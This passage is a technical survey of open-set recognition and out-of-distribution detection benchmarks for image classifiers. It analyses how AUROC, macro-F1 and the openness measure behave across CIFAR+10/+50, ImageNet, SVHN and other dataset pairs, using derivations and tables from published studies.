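Suppose that 45 of 50 unknown classes have an AUROC of 0.98, and that the other five resemble the known classes and have an AUROC of 0.80. With all fifty classes in the test,

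$$\frac{45 \times 0.98 + 5 \times 0.80}{50} = 0.962$$

If we pick ten of the fifty classes at random, they include one of the five difficult classes on average. A set with exactly one scores (9 × 0.98 + 0.80)/10, which is again 0.962. About 31% of draws include none of the five and score 0.98, while about one in 8,400 includes all five and scores 0.89. The average over all possible draws is exactly 0.962, so the smaller test's scores vary more, but it is not easier on average.

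The formula for sampling without replacement gives the size of the noise. If the per-class AUROCs have standard deviation σ and a test contains *m* of *M* classes, the standard deviation of the test's AUROC is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}} \sqrt{\frac{M-m}{M-1}}$$

In the example, σ is 0.054, which gives 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. Averaging over five independent draws, as most papers do, reduces this to 0.7 points. A gap of about one point between a ten-class and a fifty-class test could therefore come from the draw alone.

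The intuition behind the rule has some basis, because a larger set of unknown classes is more likely to include at least one that looks like a known class. In the example, the full set of fifty always includes the difficult classes, whereas 31% of the ten-class draws include none of them. A measure of performance on the worst class would therefore tend to fall as the number of classes grows. AUROC does not, because easy classes are added along with difficult ones.

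The derivation holds only if an image's score does not depend on the other test images, which rules out methods that train on unlabelled test images, such as IT-OSR-TransP. The known classes must also stay the same, since adding a known class means training a different network.

### The gap between CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50

The retrained MLS baseline of Vaze and colleagues scored 97.9 on CIFAR+10 and 96.5 on CIFAR+50, a gap of 1.4 points. Their full comparison table has the same sign in every row, and they left CIFAR+10 out of one plot because its points almost coincided with those of CIFAR+50. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found a larger gap with a ResNet-18 and five runs per score. They combined three ways of training with many ways of scoring an image, some of which appear here with their AUROCs in per cent:

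| Training | Score | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | MSP | 93.81 | 90.20 | 3.61 |
| ordinary | MLS | 95.62 | 91.81 | 3.81 |
| ordinary | MLS with SHE | 74.35 | 78.02 | −3.67 |
| ARPL+CS | MLS | 96.58 | 94.67 | 1.91 |
| outlier exposure | MLS | 99.32 | 98.72 | 0.60 |
| outlier exposure | MLS with SHE | 76.45 | 87.05 | −10.60 |

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain on a collection of auxiliary images, and SHE compares the features of a test image with those of each class's training images. With SHE, CIFAR+50 is the easier test. A different selection of classes could help one score and hurt another, because the classes that are hard to detect with one score may not be hard with another. A larger number of classes could hardly have this effect.

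Two published gaps are so large that they are probably printing errors. The first is PROSER's gap of 10.7 points, which shrinks to 0.7 if its CIFAR+50 score is 95.3, as other papers list it, and not 85.3. The second is in Wang and colleagues' results for outlier exposure combined with the energy score (a smoothed version of the maximum logit) and ReAct, which truncates large activations inside the network. They list 98.74 and 78.67 for this combination, but 98.73 and 97.93 when the maximum logit replaces the energy score. The same table also lists 78.67 as the softmax score for the TinyImageNet test, so the number was probably entered in the wrong cell.

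Whether the smaller gaps can be due to chance depends on how researchers chose the classes. If the ten are a random draw from the fifty, the expected gap is zero. *Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition* (Moon, Park and colleagues) lists the class numbers for both tests. Its lists for AUROC and for F1 scores come from different earlier papers and follow different rules.

In the AUROC lists, all ten unknown classes of CIFAR+10 are animals or people in each of the five splits. One split, for example, has crab, elephant, fox, lizard, lobster, porcupine, rabbit, snail, turtle and woman. Of the fifty unknown classes of CIFAR+50, between 25 and 28 are animals or people, and the rest are things such as bottles, bridges, clouds, houses, mushrooms and oak trees. A split's CIFAR+10 classes are not drawn from its CIFAR+50 classes, since only five to seven of the ten appear in both lists.

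The pattern is consistent with drawing the ten unknown classes at random from the animals and the fifty from all non-vehicle classes. CIFAR-100 has 50 classes of animals and people, 10 of vehicles and 40 of other things, and no vehicle class appears in any of the lists. A random fifty of the 90 non-vehicle classes would include about 28 animals and people, and would share 5.6 classes on average with a random ten of the animals. In the five splits, the two lists share 7, 5, 5, 5 and 6 classes, which is also 5.6 on average.

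The F1 lists come much closer to the usual description of the tests. In every split, the fifty classes of CIFAR+50 are in random order, and the first ten are the classes of CIFAR+10. All fifty are animals or people, except that four of the five lists include "house". The averaging argument therefore applies directly, so the expected AUROC is the same for both tests.

Published descriptions don't distinguish the two versions of CIFAR+50. *Open-set Recognition via Augmentation-based Similarity Learning* says that CIFAR+50 uses all 50 animal classes of CIFAR-100. *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* describes a random selection of 50 animal classes, but CIFAR-100 has only 50, so every selection would be the same. On the AUROC lists, CIFAR+50 is a test with roughly half animals and half other things, and its score averages over the two halves.

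This gives the gap a possible meaning. Over the five AUROC lists, animals and people make up 52.4% of the CIFAR+50 classes. If they are as easy to reject as the animals in CIFAR+10, the remaining classes must account for the whole gap. For the MLS baseline of Vaze and colleagues, those classes would then have an average AUROC *x* with

$$0.524 \times 97.9 + 0.476\,x = 96.5$$

so *x* is about 95.0. The same calculation for the MLS score of Wang and colleagues with ordinary training gives 87.6. For PROSER it gives 73.5 if the CIFAR+50 score is 85.3 and 94.5 if it is 95.3, which is one more reason to distrust the lower figure.

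Clouds, roads, bridges and the sea often appear in the background of vehicle photographs, so a classifier trained on airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks might well have more trouble rejecting them than porcupines. This is a guess that per-class AUROCs would test, but the published tables give only averages. The calculation also assumes that the two groups used these lists. Vaze and colleagues took their splits from the ARPL paper, which may use different lists.

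A gap of one or two points could still be due to chance, even though it has the same sign for so many methods, because papers often reuse each other's splits. If the ten classes in the shared splits happened to be easy, they would raise the CIFAR+10 score of almost every method, and twenty rows with the same sign would be little better evidence than one. Chance is a less likely explanation for the larger gap of 3.8 points, but that gap shrinks to 0.6 points with outlier exposure on the same two tests, so it also depends on the training method.

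### Measures that depend on the number of unknown images

Precision, accuracy and macro-F1 do change between the two tests, because both have 4,000 known images but CIFAR+10 has 1,000 unknown images and CIFAR+50 has 5,000. A detector that accepts 95% of the known images and 20% of the unknown ones accepts 3,800 known images on either test. On CIFAR+10 it also accepts 200 unknown images, so 3,800 of the 4,000 accepted images are known and the precision is 95%. On CIFAR+50 it also accepts 1,000 unknown images, and the precision falls to 3,800 out of 4,800, or 79%.

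The other measures follow if the classifier names every accepted known image correctly and spreads the accepted unknown images evenly over the four known classes:

| Measure | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 |
|---|---|---|
| Known images accepted | 95% | 95% |
| Unknown images accepted | 20% | 20% |
| Precision of accepted images | 95% | 79% |
| Precision of rejected images | 80% | 95% |
| Accuracy over all images | 92% | 87% |
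| F1 of each known class | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| F1 of the "unknown" class | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

AUROC and OSCR stay the same because they do not depend on the mix of test images. The precision of accepted images and that of rejected images change in opposite directions, so authors could make the same detector look better or worse on CIFAR+50 by choosing which precision to report.

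Accuracy over all images is a weighted average of the share of known images that the classifier names correctly and the share of unknown images that it rejects. Adding unknown images gives more weight to the second share, so accuracy can rise or fall even if neither share changes. If all classes are the same size, a classifier that rejects every image has 50% accuracy with 15 known and 15 unknown classes, and 85% accuracy with 15 known and 85 unknown classes. A curve of accuracy against the number of unknown classes therefore mixes any change in difficulty with the change in the proportions of the test set.

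Average precision, a common measure in out-of-distribution detection, also depends on the share of unknown images in the test. It summarises the precision and recall of rejections over all thresholds, and with random scores it equals that share, which is 20% on CIFAR+10 and 56% on CIFAR+50. Vaze and colleagues report it for several larger tests. Their MLS baseline had a higher AUROC on the harder unknown classes of a bird species test (79.3) than on the harder ImageNet classes (72.8). But its average precision was lower on the birds, at 58.2 and 47.2 on the two groups that make up the harder set, against 68.6 on ImageNet. This is partly because unknown images make up about a quarter of each bird test and half of the ImageNet test.

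These effects come from the number of unknown images, not the number of unknown classes. If CIFAR+50 had 20 test images per unknown class, it would have 1,000 unknown images, the same as CIFAR+10, and its macro-F1 would differ only if its classes were easier or harder. The outlier-addition tests already keep the number of unknown images fixed at 10,000, whether the images come from the ten classes of LSUN or the 200 of Tiny ImageNet.

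Those tests also allow a rough check of the effect of class count, since cropped Tiny ImageNet has twenty times as many unknown classes as cropped LSUN but the same number of images. In the macro-F1 table of *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition*, the CSSR method scores 1.2 points higher against LSUN than against Tiny ImageNet. C2AE scores 5.4 points higher against Tiny ImageNet, and CGDL, another reconstruction method, also does better there, scoring 84.0 compared with 80.6 against LSUN. The softmax baseline hardly changes. Because the kind of image changes too, the comparison can't separate the two effects, but it gives no sign that more classes reliably make a test harder.

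### Ten times as many unknown classes on ImageNet

A cleaner experiment keeps the source of the images fixed and varies only the number of unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues did this with networks trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. They took the unknown classes from ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned version of the full ImageNet database. It has about 11,000 classes, including the 1,000 known ones. They drew 1,000 of the other classes at random, then 10,000, which is nearly all of them. AUROC was about 0.6 points lower with 10,000 unknown classes than with 1,000.

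The averaging argument predicts no drop on average, but chance might explain a drop of 0.6 points. If the per-class AUROCs had a standard deviation of 15 points, the AUROC for a random 1,000 of the 10,000 classes would have a standard deviation of about 0.45 points around the score for all 10,000. A drop of 0.6 is only 1.3 times that. Vaze and colleagues mention the result in a single sentence and give no spread, so the drop could be real or due to chance, but the tenfold increase in classes clearly had no large effect.

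They then compared two sets of 1,000 unknown classes, one closer to the known classes in ImageNet's category hierarchy and one more distant. MLS scored 78.7 on the more distant set and 72.8 on the closer one, and ARPL scored 79.3 and 74.0. Switching to the closer set lowered scores by five to six points, roughly ten times the effect of changing the number of unknown classes.

The two results are also consistent with each other. The random sets mix near and distant classes in about the same proportions, whatever their size, whereas the closer set changes those proportions. Adding classes in order of increasing similarity to the known ones could make AUROC fall steadily with the count, but the fall would be due to the order rather than the number of classes.

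### Openness as a predictor

When the classifier has to recognise all *K* of its training classes and the test adds *U* unknown ones, the openness formula simplifies to

$$O = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + U/(2K)}}$$

so openness depends only on the ratio of unknown to known classes. Four known and ten unknown classes have the same openness as 400 known and 1,000 unknown ones. If openness measured difficulty, AUROC should fall as it rises. The table compares it with the MLS scores of Vaze and colleagues. MNIST and SVHN are collections of handwritten digits and street-view house numbers.

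| Test | Known / unknown classes | Openness (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 / 4 | 13.4 | 99.3 |
| SVHN | 6 / 4 | 13.4 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 13.4 | 93.6 |
| ImageNet, distant classes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 18.4 | 78.7 |
| ImageNet, closer classes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 18.4 | 72.8 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 / 10 | 33.3 | 97.9 |
| TinyImageNet 20/180 | 20 / 180 | 57.4 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 / 50 | 62.9 | 96.5 |

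Across the six small tests, the correlation between openness and AUROC is −0.51, but it is 0.01 without TinyImageNet. CIFAR+50, the most open test, has a higher score than the six-against-four test on CIFAR-10, which is among the least open. The ImageNet tests have low openness and the lowest scores. Wang and colleagues found a similar order with a larger network, which scored 95.6 on CIFAR+10, 92.5 on the six-against-four test, 91.8 on CIFAR+50 and 81.3 on TinyImageNet.

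Openness predicts AUROC poorly, most clearly in the ImageNet experiments. Increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 raised openness from 18.4% to 59.2% but lowered AUROC by only 0.6 points. Replacing the distant set of unknown classes with the closer one left openness at 18.4% but lowered AUROC by more than five points.

The number of known classes probably matters more than the number of unknown classes, but in some tests its effect is the opposite of what openness implies. Adding known classes lowers openness, which should make a test easier, but it also makes classification harder. The 1,000 ImageNet classes and the 20 Tiny ImageNet classes are harder to tell apart than four kinds of vehicle, and classifiers that are less accurate on the known classes tend to reject unknown ones less well.

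Scores can vary widely even when openness does not change. In a master's project at the University of Zurich, *Open-Set Recognition: Modular Framework Expansion and Benchmarking*, Qin and Zhao (2025) wrote CIFAR+U, a configurable version of the CIFAR tests in which the user sets the number of unknown classes. In a separate experiment, they kept the number at ten and changed which classes were unknown. They trained a ResNet-18 for 50 epochs on the four CIFAR-10 vehicle classes and tested it against ten CIFAR-100 vehicles, such as bus, train and tractor, and against ten kinds of flower, fruit and vegetable. MLS scored 65.8 on the vehicles and 84.7 on the plants. Openness is 33.3% for both tests, the same as for CIFAR+10.

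When the known classes were six animal classes, MLS scored between 73.2 and 87.5 on four different sets of ten unknown classes, although openness was again the same for every set (26.1%). The ranking did not even follow similarity in meaning, since large herbivores and medium-sized mammals were the easiest set to reject and household furniture and kitchen utensils the hardest. The networks were only 90.7% accurate on the vehicles and 80% on the animals, so better-trained ones might show smaller differences.

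Under the averaging formula, merging the ten vehicles and the ten plants into one test of twenty unknown classes would give an AUROC of (65.8 + 84.7)/2, or 75.3. Adding ten classes would raise the vehicle test's AUROC by 9.5 points and lower the plant test's by 9.4, while openness would rise from 33.3% to 46.5% in both cases.

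## Experiments that change the pair of datasets

Replacing the dataset that supplies the unknown images can change the AUROC of a trained classifier by 20 points, far more than adding unknown classes does. It can also reorder the detectors, and the best one on one dataset pair may be the worst on another.

### One CIFAR-10 classifier against several datasets

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-34 on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it against images from five other datasets. They applied four scores for how "known" an image is to the same network, and used no unknown images to train or tune the scores.

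One score is MSP. Another is ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, which divides the logits by a temperature *T* before the softmax step and can also alter the input image slightly. Tajwar and colleagues set *T* to 1,000 and left the image unaltered. At such a high temperature the softmax function is almost linear, so with *K* known classes

$$\max_c \frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{l_k/T}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{l_{\max} - \bar{l}}{T}\right)$$

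where $\bar{l}$ is the average logit. In this form ODIN ranks images by how far the largest logit lies above the average one.

The remaining two scores measure distances between feature vectors. The Mahalanobis score is

$$S(x) = -\min_c \, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

where φ(x) is the feature vector of the image, $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class *c*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary within classes. A deviation counts for less in a direction in which the training images also vary a lot. Pairwise OOD detection (POD), which Tajwar and colleagues propose, compares the image with 20 training images of each class, averages the squared distances within each class and takes the smallest average.

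The table gives AUROCs in per cent, averaged over three runs. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces.

| Unknown images | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | POD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 90.0 | 90.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| LSUN, resized | 93.2 | 94.1 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| SVHN | 95.0 | 95.7 | 95.1 | 94.7 |
| CelebA | 74.3 | 67.6 | 76.0 | 77.0 |

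Tiny ImageNet is easier to reject than CIFAR-100 with all four scores, by 3.0 to 4.8 points. The reason can't be determined from this experiment, because the two datasets differ in both classes and images, and resizing left flaws in the Tiny ImageNet files. ODIN scores highest on SVHN and lowest on CIFAR-100 and CelebA, while POD scores lowest on SVHN and highest on CelebA.

AUROC understates some of the differences between detectors. Tajwar and colleagues also report the share of known images that a detector wrongly rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the unknown ones. Against Tiny ImageNet, this share is 53.8% for MSP and 23.0% for the Mahalanobis score, although their AUROCs are only 3.1 points apart. Against CIFAR-100, the shares are 68.9% and 39.8%.

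Wang and colleagues report scores for three other common sources of unknown images. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, MSP scored 93.7 on SVHN, 91.4 on Textures (photographs of surfaces and patterns) and 90.8 on Places365 (photographs of scenes). Textures and Places365 are therefore about as hard as the resized Tiny ImageNet images in the table above, though the two groups used different networks.

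*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, sorts such datasets into a near and a far group. With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far group contains MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365. The names suggest that the far group should be easier, but this depends on the detector. *OODD* (2025) reports results on this benchmark for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet as the near group:

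| Score | Near group | Far group |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 80.91 | 79.77 |
| KNN | 80.18 | 82.40 |

KNN measures the distance from an image's feature vector to its nearest neighbours among the training images. Energy is slightly better than KNN on the near group but clearly worse on the far group. Energy also does worse on the far group than on the near group.

### Sixteen pairs and two amounts of training data

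Tajwar and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in turn as the known dataset and drew unknown images from seven datasets. Of the 21 combinations, they dropped the three that pair a dataset with itself. They also dropped CIFAR-10 with STL-10, because the two share nine of their ten classes, and CIFAR-100 with CelebA, because CIFAR-100 includes people.

No score was best on all 16 remaining pairs. The Mahalanobis score and ODIN each beat MSP on 14, and the Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 12. When Tajwar and colleagues trained the networks on a tenth of the images, ODIN beat the Mahalanobis score on 13 of the 16 pairs. The table gives the AUROCs from which these counts come.

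| Known | Unknown | ODIN, all data | Mahalanobis, all data | ODIN, a tenth | Mahalanobis, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 89.7 | 79.0 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.7 | 95.1 | 55.5 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 67.6 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 65.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.4 | 93.1 | 77.6 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 94.1 | 94.9 | 84.8 | 82.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
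| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.2 | 88.1 | 52.8 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 79.8 | 77.6 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 83.1 | 83.7 | 66.8 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 84.7 | 86.9 | 68.4 | 50.9 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 95.9 | 96.3 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| SVHN | STL-10 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 93.5 | 92.4 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 97.0 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 93.8 |
| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 95.6 | 96.1 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
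| SVHN | LSUN | 95.2 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 92.1 |

The counts ignore the size of each win. With a tenth of the data, six of ODIN's 13 wins come from the SVHN classifier, all by 1.2 points or less. Two of the Mahalanobis score's three wins are by 34.2 and 29.5 points, both against SVHN images, where ODIN performs close to chance. Over all 16 pairs, ODIN averages 77.8 and the Mahalanobis score 77.6, compared with 88.5 and 89.9 when all the training data is used. A researcher could make either score look better on small training sets by choosing which pairs to report.

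Tajwar and colleagues attribute the Mahalanobis score's decline to the covariance matrix. A ResNet-34 feature vector has 512 entries, so the matrix has 131,328 distinct values, while a tenth of CIFAR-10 is only 5,000 images. This is plausible, but the classifiers' accuracy also fell from 95.8% to 82.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.3% to 37.4% on CIFAR-100, so the feature vectors had probably become less useful.

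Swapping which CIFAR dataset is known reverses the ranking of four methods. With CIFAR-10 known and CIFAR-100 unknown, the order from best to worst is Mahalanobis (89.7), POD (89.3), MSP (86.7), and ODIN (85.6). With CIFAR-100 known and CIFAR-10 unknown, it is ODIN (78.5), MSP (78.1), POD (76.0), and Mahalanobis (75.3). Tajwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which MSP beat the Mahalanobis score on pairs of similar datasets such as these, but in their own results MSP does so only when CIFAR-100 is known.

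Rejecting CIFAR-10 images with a CIFAR-100 classifier remains difficult. In 2021 Vaze and colleagues reached an AUROC of 77.7 with MLS on a ResNet-50 they trained themselves and 83.2 on a stronger network trained by another group. OpenHybrid's published score was 85.6. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, and reports 84.2. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the known images, its detector still accepts 60.1% of the CIFAR-10 images. The same method reaches an AUROC of 100 when separating CIFAR-10 from MNIST, so averaging the two pairs would make it hard to see how little progress there has been on the harder one.

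### Two toy datasets that reverse the ranking

To explain such reversals, Tajwar and colleagues built two datasets of points in a plane, each with two known classes and a group of unknown points. They compared MSP from a linear classifier with a distance score, the negative distance from a test point to the nearest training point. Both approaches classify every known test point correctly, so any difference between them comes from how they treat the unknown points.

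In the first dataset, the two known classes are clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the unknown points are a cluster around (6.5, 6.5). All three have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. By symmetry, the boundary between the known classes runs through about (−6, −6). The centre of each known cluster is 5.7 units from this boundary, and the centre of the unknown cluster is 17.7 units from it, beyond the known class around (−2, −2).

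The confidence of a linear classifier grows with distance from the boundary. If the confidence at distance *d* is $1/(1 + e^{-d/2})$, a typical known point gets 0.94 and a typical unknown point gets 0.9999. Every unknown point gets higher confidence than every known point, so the AUROC of MSP is 0%. The AUROC of the distance score is 100%, because the unknown points lie about 12 units from the nearest known cluster, whereas known points have training points close by.

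The second dataset has unknown points between the known classes. The first known class has nine points on a circle of radius 2.5 around (−5, −5) and six stray points near (−0.8, −0.8). The second has 15 points on a circle of the same radius around (8, 8). Ten unknown points lie near (0, 0), close to the strays. Tajwar and colleagues used a random half of the known points for training and the rest for testing.

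A boundary halfway between the nearest points of the two classes would cross the diagonal at about (2.7, 2.7). The centre of the unknown cluster is 3.8 units from this boundary, while the closest known points on either side are about 4.9 units away. The unknown points therefore get the lowest confidence, and MSP has an AUROC of 100%.

The distance score fails here because of the strays. An unknown point is typically about 1.1 units from the centre of the stray cluster, so it has a training point nearby. Neighbouring points on the first circle are 1.7 units apart, and because half of them are missing from the training set, the nearest training point to a known test point may be twice as far round the circle. Many known points are therefore farther from the training data than the unknown ones are, and the AUROC falls to 32.5%.

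Small changes to the distance rule matter as much as the choice between distance and confidence. On the second toy dataset, averaging the distances within each class, as POD does, raises the AUROC from 32.5% to 100%, because a few outliers have little effect on an average. If the rule also averages over the classes, the AUROC drops to 0%, because the unknown points lie between the two classes and known points are far from the other class. On real images, with a tenth of CIFAR-10 for training, also averaging over the classes lowered POD's AUROC from 76.2% to 44.1% when the unknowns came from SVHN but raised it from 77.4% to 82.7% when they came from LSUN.

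The toy datasets show that neither kind of score is better in general, because MSP works if unknown images fall near the boundaries between known classes, and a distance score works if they fall far from all training images. But Tajwar and colleagues designed both toy datasets by hand and did not measure which arrangement the feature vectors of CIFAR-100 or SVHN images resemble, so their explanation fits the reversals in their tables without predicting which score will do better on a new pair of datasets.

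### Whether rankings carry over between kinds of test

Wang and colleagues conclude that methods that do well in out-of-distribution detection tend to do well in open-set recognition too. They tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on six other datasets (SVHN, Textures, Places365, LSUN cropped, LSUN resized and iSUN) and compared the results with four open-set tests: CIFAR-10 split into six known and four unknown classes, CIFAR+10, CIFAR+50, and TinyImageNet with 20 known and 180 unknown classes. The methods they compared include GODIN, a variant of ODIN with learnable parameters.

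| Training | Score | SVHN | Textures | Places365 | Mean of six datasets | CIFAR+50 | Six against four | TinyImageNet 20/180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | MSP | 93.65 | 91.35 | 90.77 | 93.41 | 90.20 | 91.78 | 79.82 |
| ordinary | MLS | 94.49 | 91.54 | 91.64 | 94.38 | 91.81 | 92.54 | 81.31 |
| ordinary | Energy | 94.64 | 91.64 | 91.78 | 94.53 | 91.86 | 92.52 | 81.28 |
| ordinary | ODIN | 92.23 | 83.76 | 90.88 | 92.22 | 80.22 | 89.77 | 80.96 |
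| ordinary | GODIN | 97.60 | 96.21 | 94.33 | 97.21 | 87.38 | 90.22 | 76.05 |
| ARPL+CS | MSP | 93.41 | 91.64 | 90.77 | 93.07 | 94.03 | 92.53 | 82.80 |
| ARPL+CS | MLS | 96.36 | 90.20 | 93.29 | 95.05 | 94.67 | 93.16 | 84.79 |
| ARPL+CS | Energy | 96.52 | 90.11 | 93.45 | 95.18 | 94.82 | 93.22 | 82.10 |
| ARPL+CS | ODIN | 75.92 | 71.64 | 75.97 | 83.35 | 71.52 | 58.04 | 63.13 |
| ARPL+CS | GODIN | 95.78 | 89.61 | 92.59 | 94.41 | 93.76 | 91.99 | 81.25 |

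The published mean for ODIN with ordinary training is 90.88, which repeats its Places365 score. The six scores actually average 92.22.

With ordinary training, GODIN beats MSP by 3.8 points on the six foreign datasets, but trails it by 2.8 points on CIFAR+50 and 3.8 on the TinyImageNet test. MLS and the energy score stay near the top throughout. ODIN beats MSP by 1.3 points on resized LSUN (96.2 against 94.9), but trails it by ten points on CIFAR+50.

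The claim of a strong correlation holds better for weak scoring rules than for strong ones. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a plot that averages over scoring rules for each training method, so it cannot show reversals between rules. To check the claim directly, one can rank the 11 scoring rules they tried with ordinary training by their mean on the six foreign datasets, and again by their mean on the four open-set tests. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.83. Much of it comes from rules that do badly everywhere. Among the eight rules that average above 90 on the foreign datasets, it is 0.60.

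Two of the four open-set tests, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, are cross-dataset tests. If we keep only the two same-dataset tests and the ten rules with scores on both, the rank correlation with the foreign datasets drops to 0.41. GODIN ranks first on the foreign datasets but ninth of ten on the same-dataset tests. With ARPL+CS training, the corresponding correlation is 0.81, so training also affects how closely the rankings agree.

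GODIN's pattern of results is what one would expect if the method responded partly to the source of the images, which differs between known and unknown classes only in the foreign-dataset tests. The results do not establish this explanation, because the tests also differ in their known classes. The foreign-dataset tests use all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the others use four, six or 20.

Wang and colleagues also ran the tests after training with MixUp. Their own conclusion is that MixUp hurts scores that depend on the size of the features, but the damage depends on the test:

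| MLS on | Ordinary training | With MixUp |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of six foreign datasets | 94.38 | 86.57 |
| Textures | 91.54 | 79.62 |
| Six against four | 92.54 | 92.88 |
| CIFAR+10 | 95.62 | 95.99 |
| CIFAR+50 | 91.81 | 92.16 |
| TinyImageNet 20/180 | 81.31 | 81.55 |

MixUp lowered the average on the foreign datasets by 7.8 points and slightly raised all four of the other scores, so whether it looks harmful depends on whether it is tested on foreign datasets or with the usual open-set tests. The small gain on TinyImageNet also differs from the losses that Jia and colleagues found there in all seven of their networks, so the network or the training recipe probably matters as well.

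Results on CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 change in the same way as results on the same-dataset tests here, although their unknown classes come from another dataset. This may be because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 look so alike that changing the dataset adds little covariate shift. If so, cross-dataset tests differ considerably in how much covariate shift they involve, and a result on CIFAR+50 is a poor guide to how a method will do on Textures or SVHN.

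### Visual distance and ease of rejection

One might expect images to become easier to reject as they look less like the training images. Vaze and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-100 against random Gaussian noise, SVHN house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, and found no such order:

| Unknown images | ARPL+CS | MLS | MLS, stronger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 67.6 | 73.5 | 78.9 |
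| CIFAR-10 | 73.0 | 77.7 | 83.2 |
| SVHN | 77.9 | 83.3 | 88.9 |

All three detectors found noise the hardest of the three datasets to reject, even though it contains no objects. CIFAR-10 photographs, the closest in appearance to the training images, came in the middle. Yoshihashi and colleagues had left random noise out of their tests with CIFAR-10 classifiers because they considered it too easy, so its difficulty evidently depends on the classifier and the score. With outlier exposure, the results did follow the order that visual distance would suggest, with 95.7 on noise, 86.9 on SVHN and 75.7 on CIFAR-10.

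CelebA is a similar case in the experiments by Tajwar and colleagues. CIFAR-10 has no class of people, but a classifier trained on it was worse at rejecting celebrity faces than the animals, plants and household objects of CIFAR-100, by 12.4 points with MSP and 18.0 with ODIN.

Measurements inside a network suggest how this can happen. Wang and colleagues recorded the largest activation at four stages of a ResNet-18 trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. For the six held-out classes, the activations were similar to those for known images in the early stages and differed only in later ones. For some other datasets, such as SVHN, they differed greatly in the early stages but less in later ones. MLS uses only the last layer's output, so it can miss a large difference in the early stages. This might also explain the result for noise, though Wang and colleagues did not run this analysis on noise images.

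Vaze and colleagues take the noise result as evidence that detecting any change in the images and detecting new classes may need different solutions. Their comparison uses only one dataset of known classes, but it rules out visual distance as a general measure of difficulty.

The link between closed-set accuracy and rejection also varies with the pair. For four ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between accuracy and the AUROC against CIFAR-10. Tajwar and colleagues trained one type of network, a Wide-ResNet, on CIFAR-10 for between 50 and 500 epochs, with three networks for each length of training, and tested it against SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Accuracy kept rising with longer training, but AUROC appeared to fall after 200 epochs and varied far more from run to run. The results are compatible, since the first study varied the size of the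 network and the second varied the length of training. However, the gains from longer training on the standard open-set tests need not appear when the unknown images come from SVHN.

### Recent detectors on several unknown datasets

Work from 2025 and 2026 still finds exceptions to its own best results. The detector in *GHOST* combines a logit with a measure of distance. For each known class, it stores the mean $\mu_d$ and standard deviation $\sigma_d$ of every feature *d* over the correctly classified training images. For a test image it computes

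$$s = \sum_d \frac{|\phi_d - \mu_d|}{\sigma_d}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{l_{\max}}{s}$$

using the values of the predicted class, and accepts the image if γ is high enough. An image with a large logit can still fail if its features are unusual for its class.

This combination would correct MSP's error on the first toy dataset. If the logit grows in proportion to distance from the boundary, the unknown points have about three times the logit of the known points but about 20 times the deviation *s*, so their γ is much lower.

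The tests use networks trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. The table shows AUROCs for MAE-H, a large transformer. Vaze and colleagues selected the distant and closer classes from the full ImageNet database. NINCO is a collection designed to exclude ImageNet classes, and OpenImage-O contains images from a public database.

| Unknown images | GHOST | MSP | MLS | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
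| ImageNet, distant classes | 84 | 80 | 75 | 86 |
| ImageNet, closer classes | 81 | 75 | 71 | 70 |
| NINCO | 91 | 83 | 79 | 84 |
| OpenImage-O | 95 | 87 | 82 | 94 |

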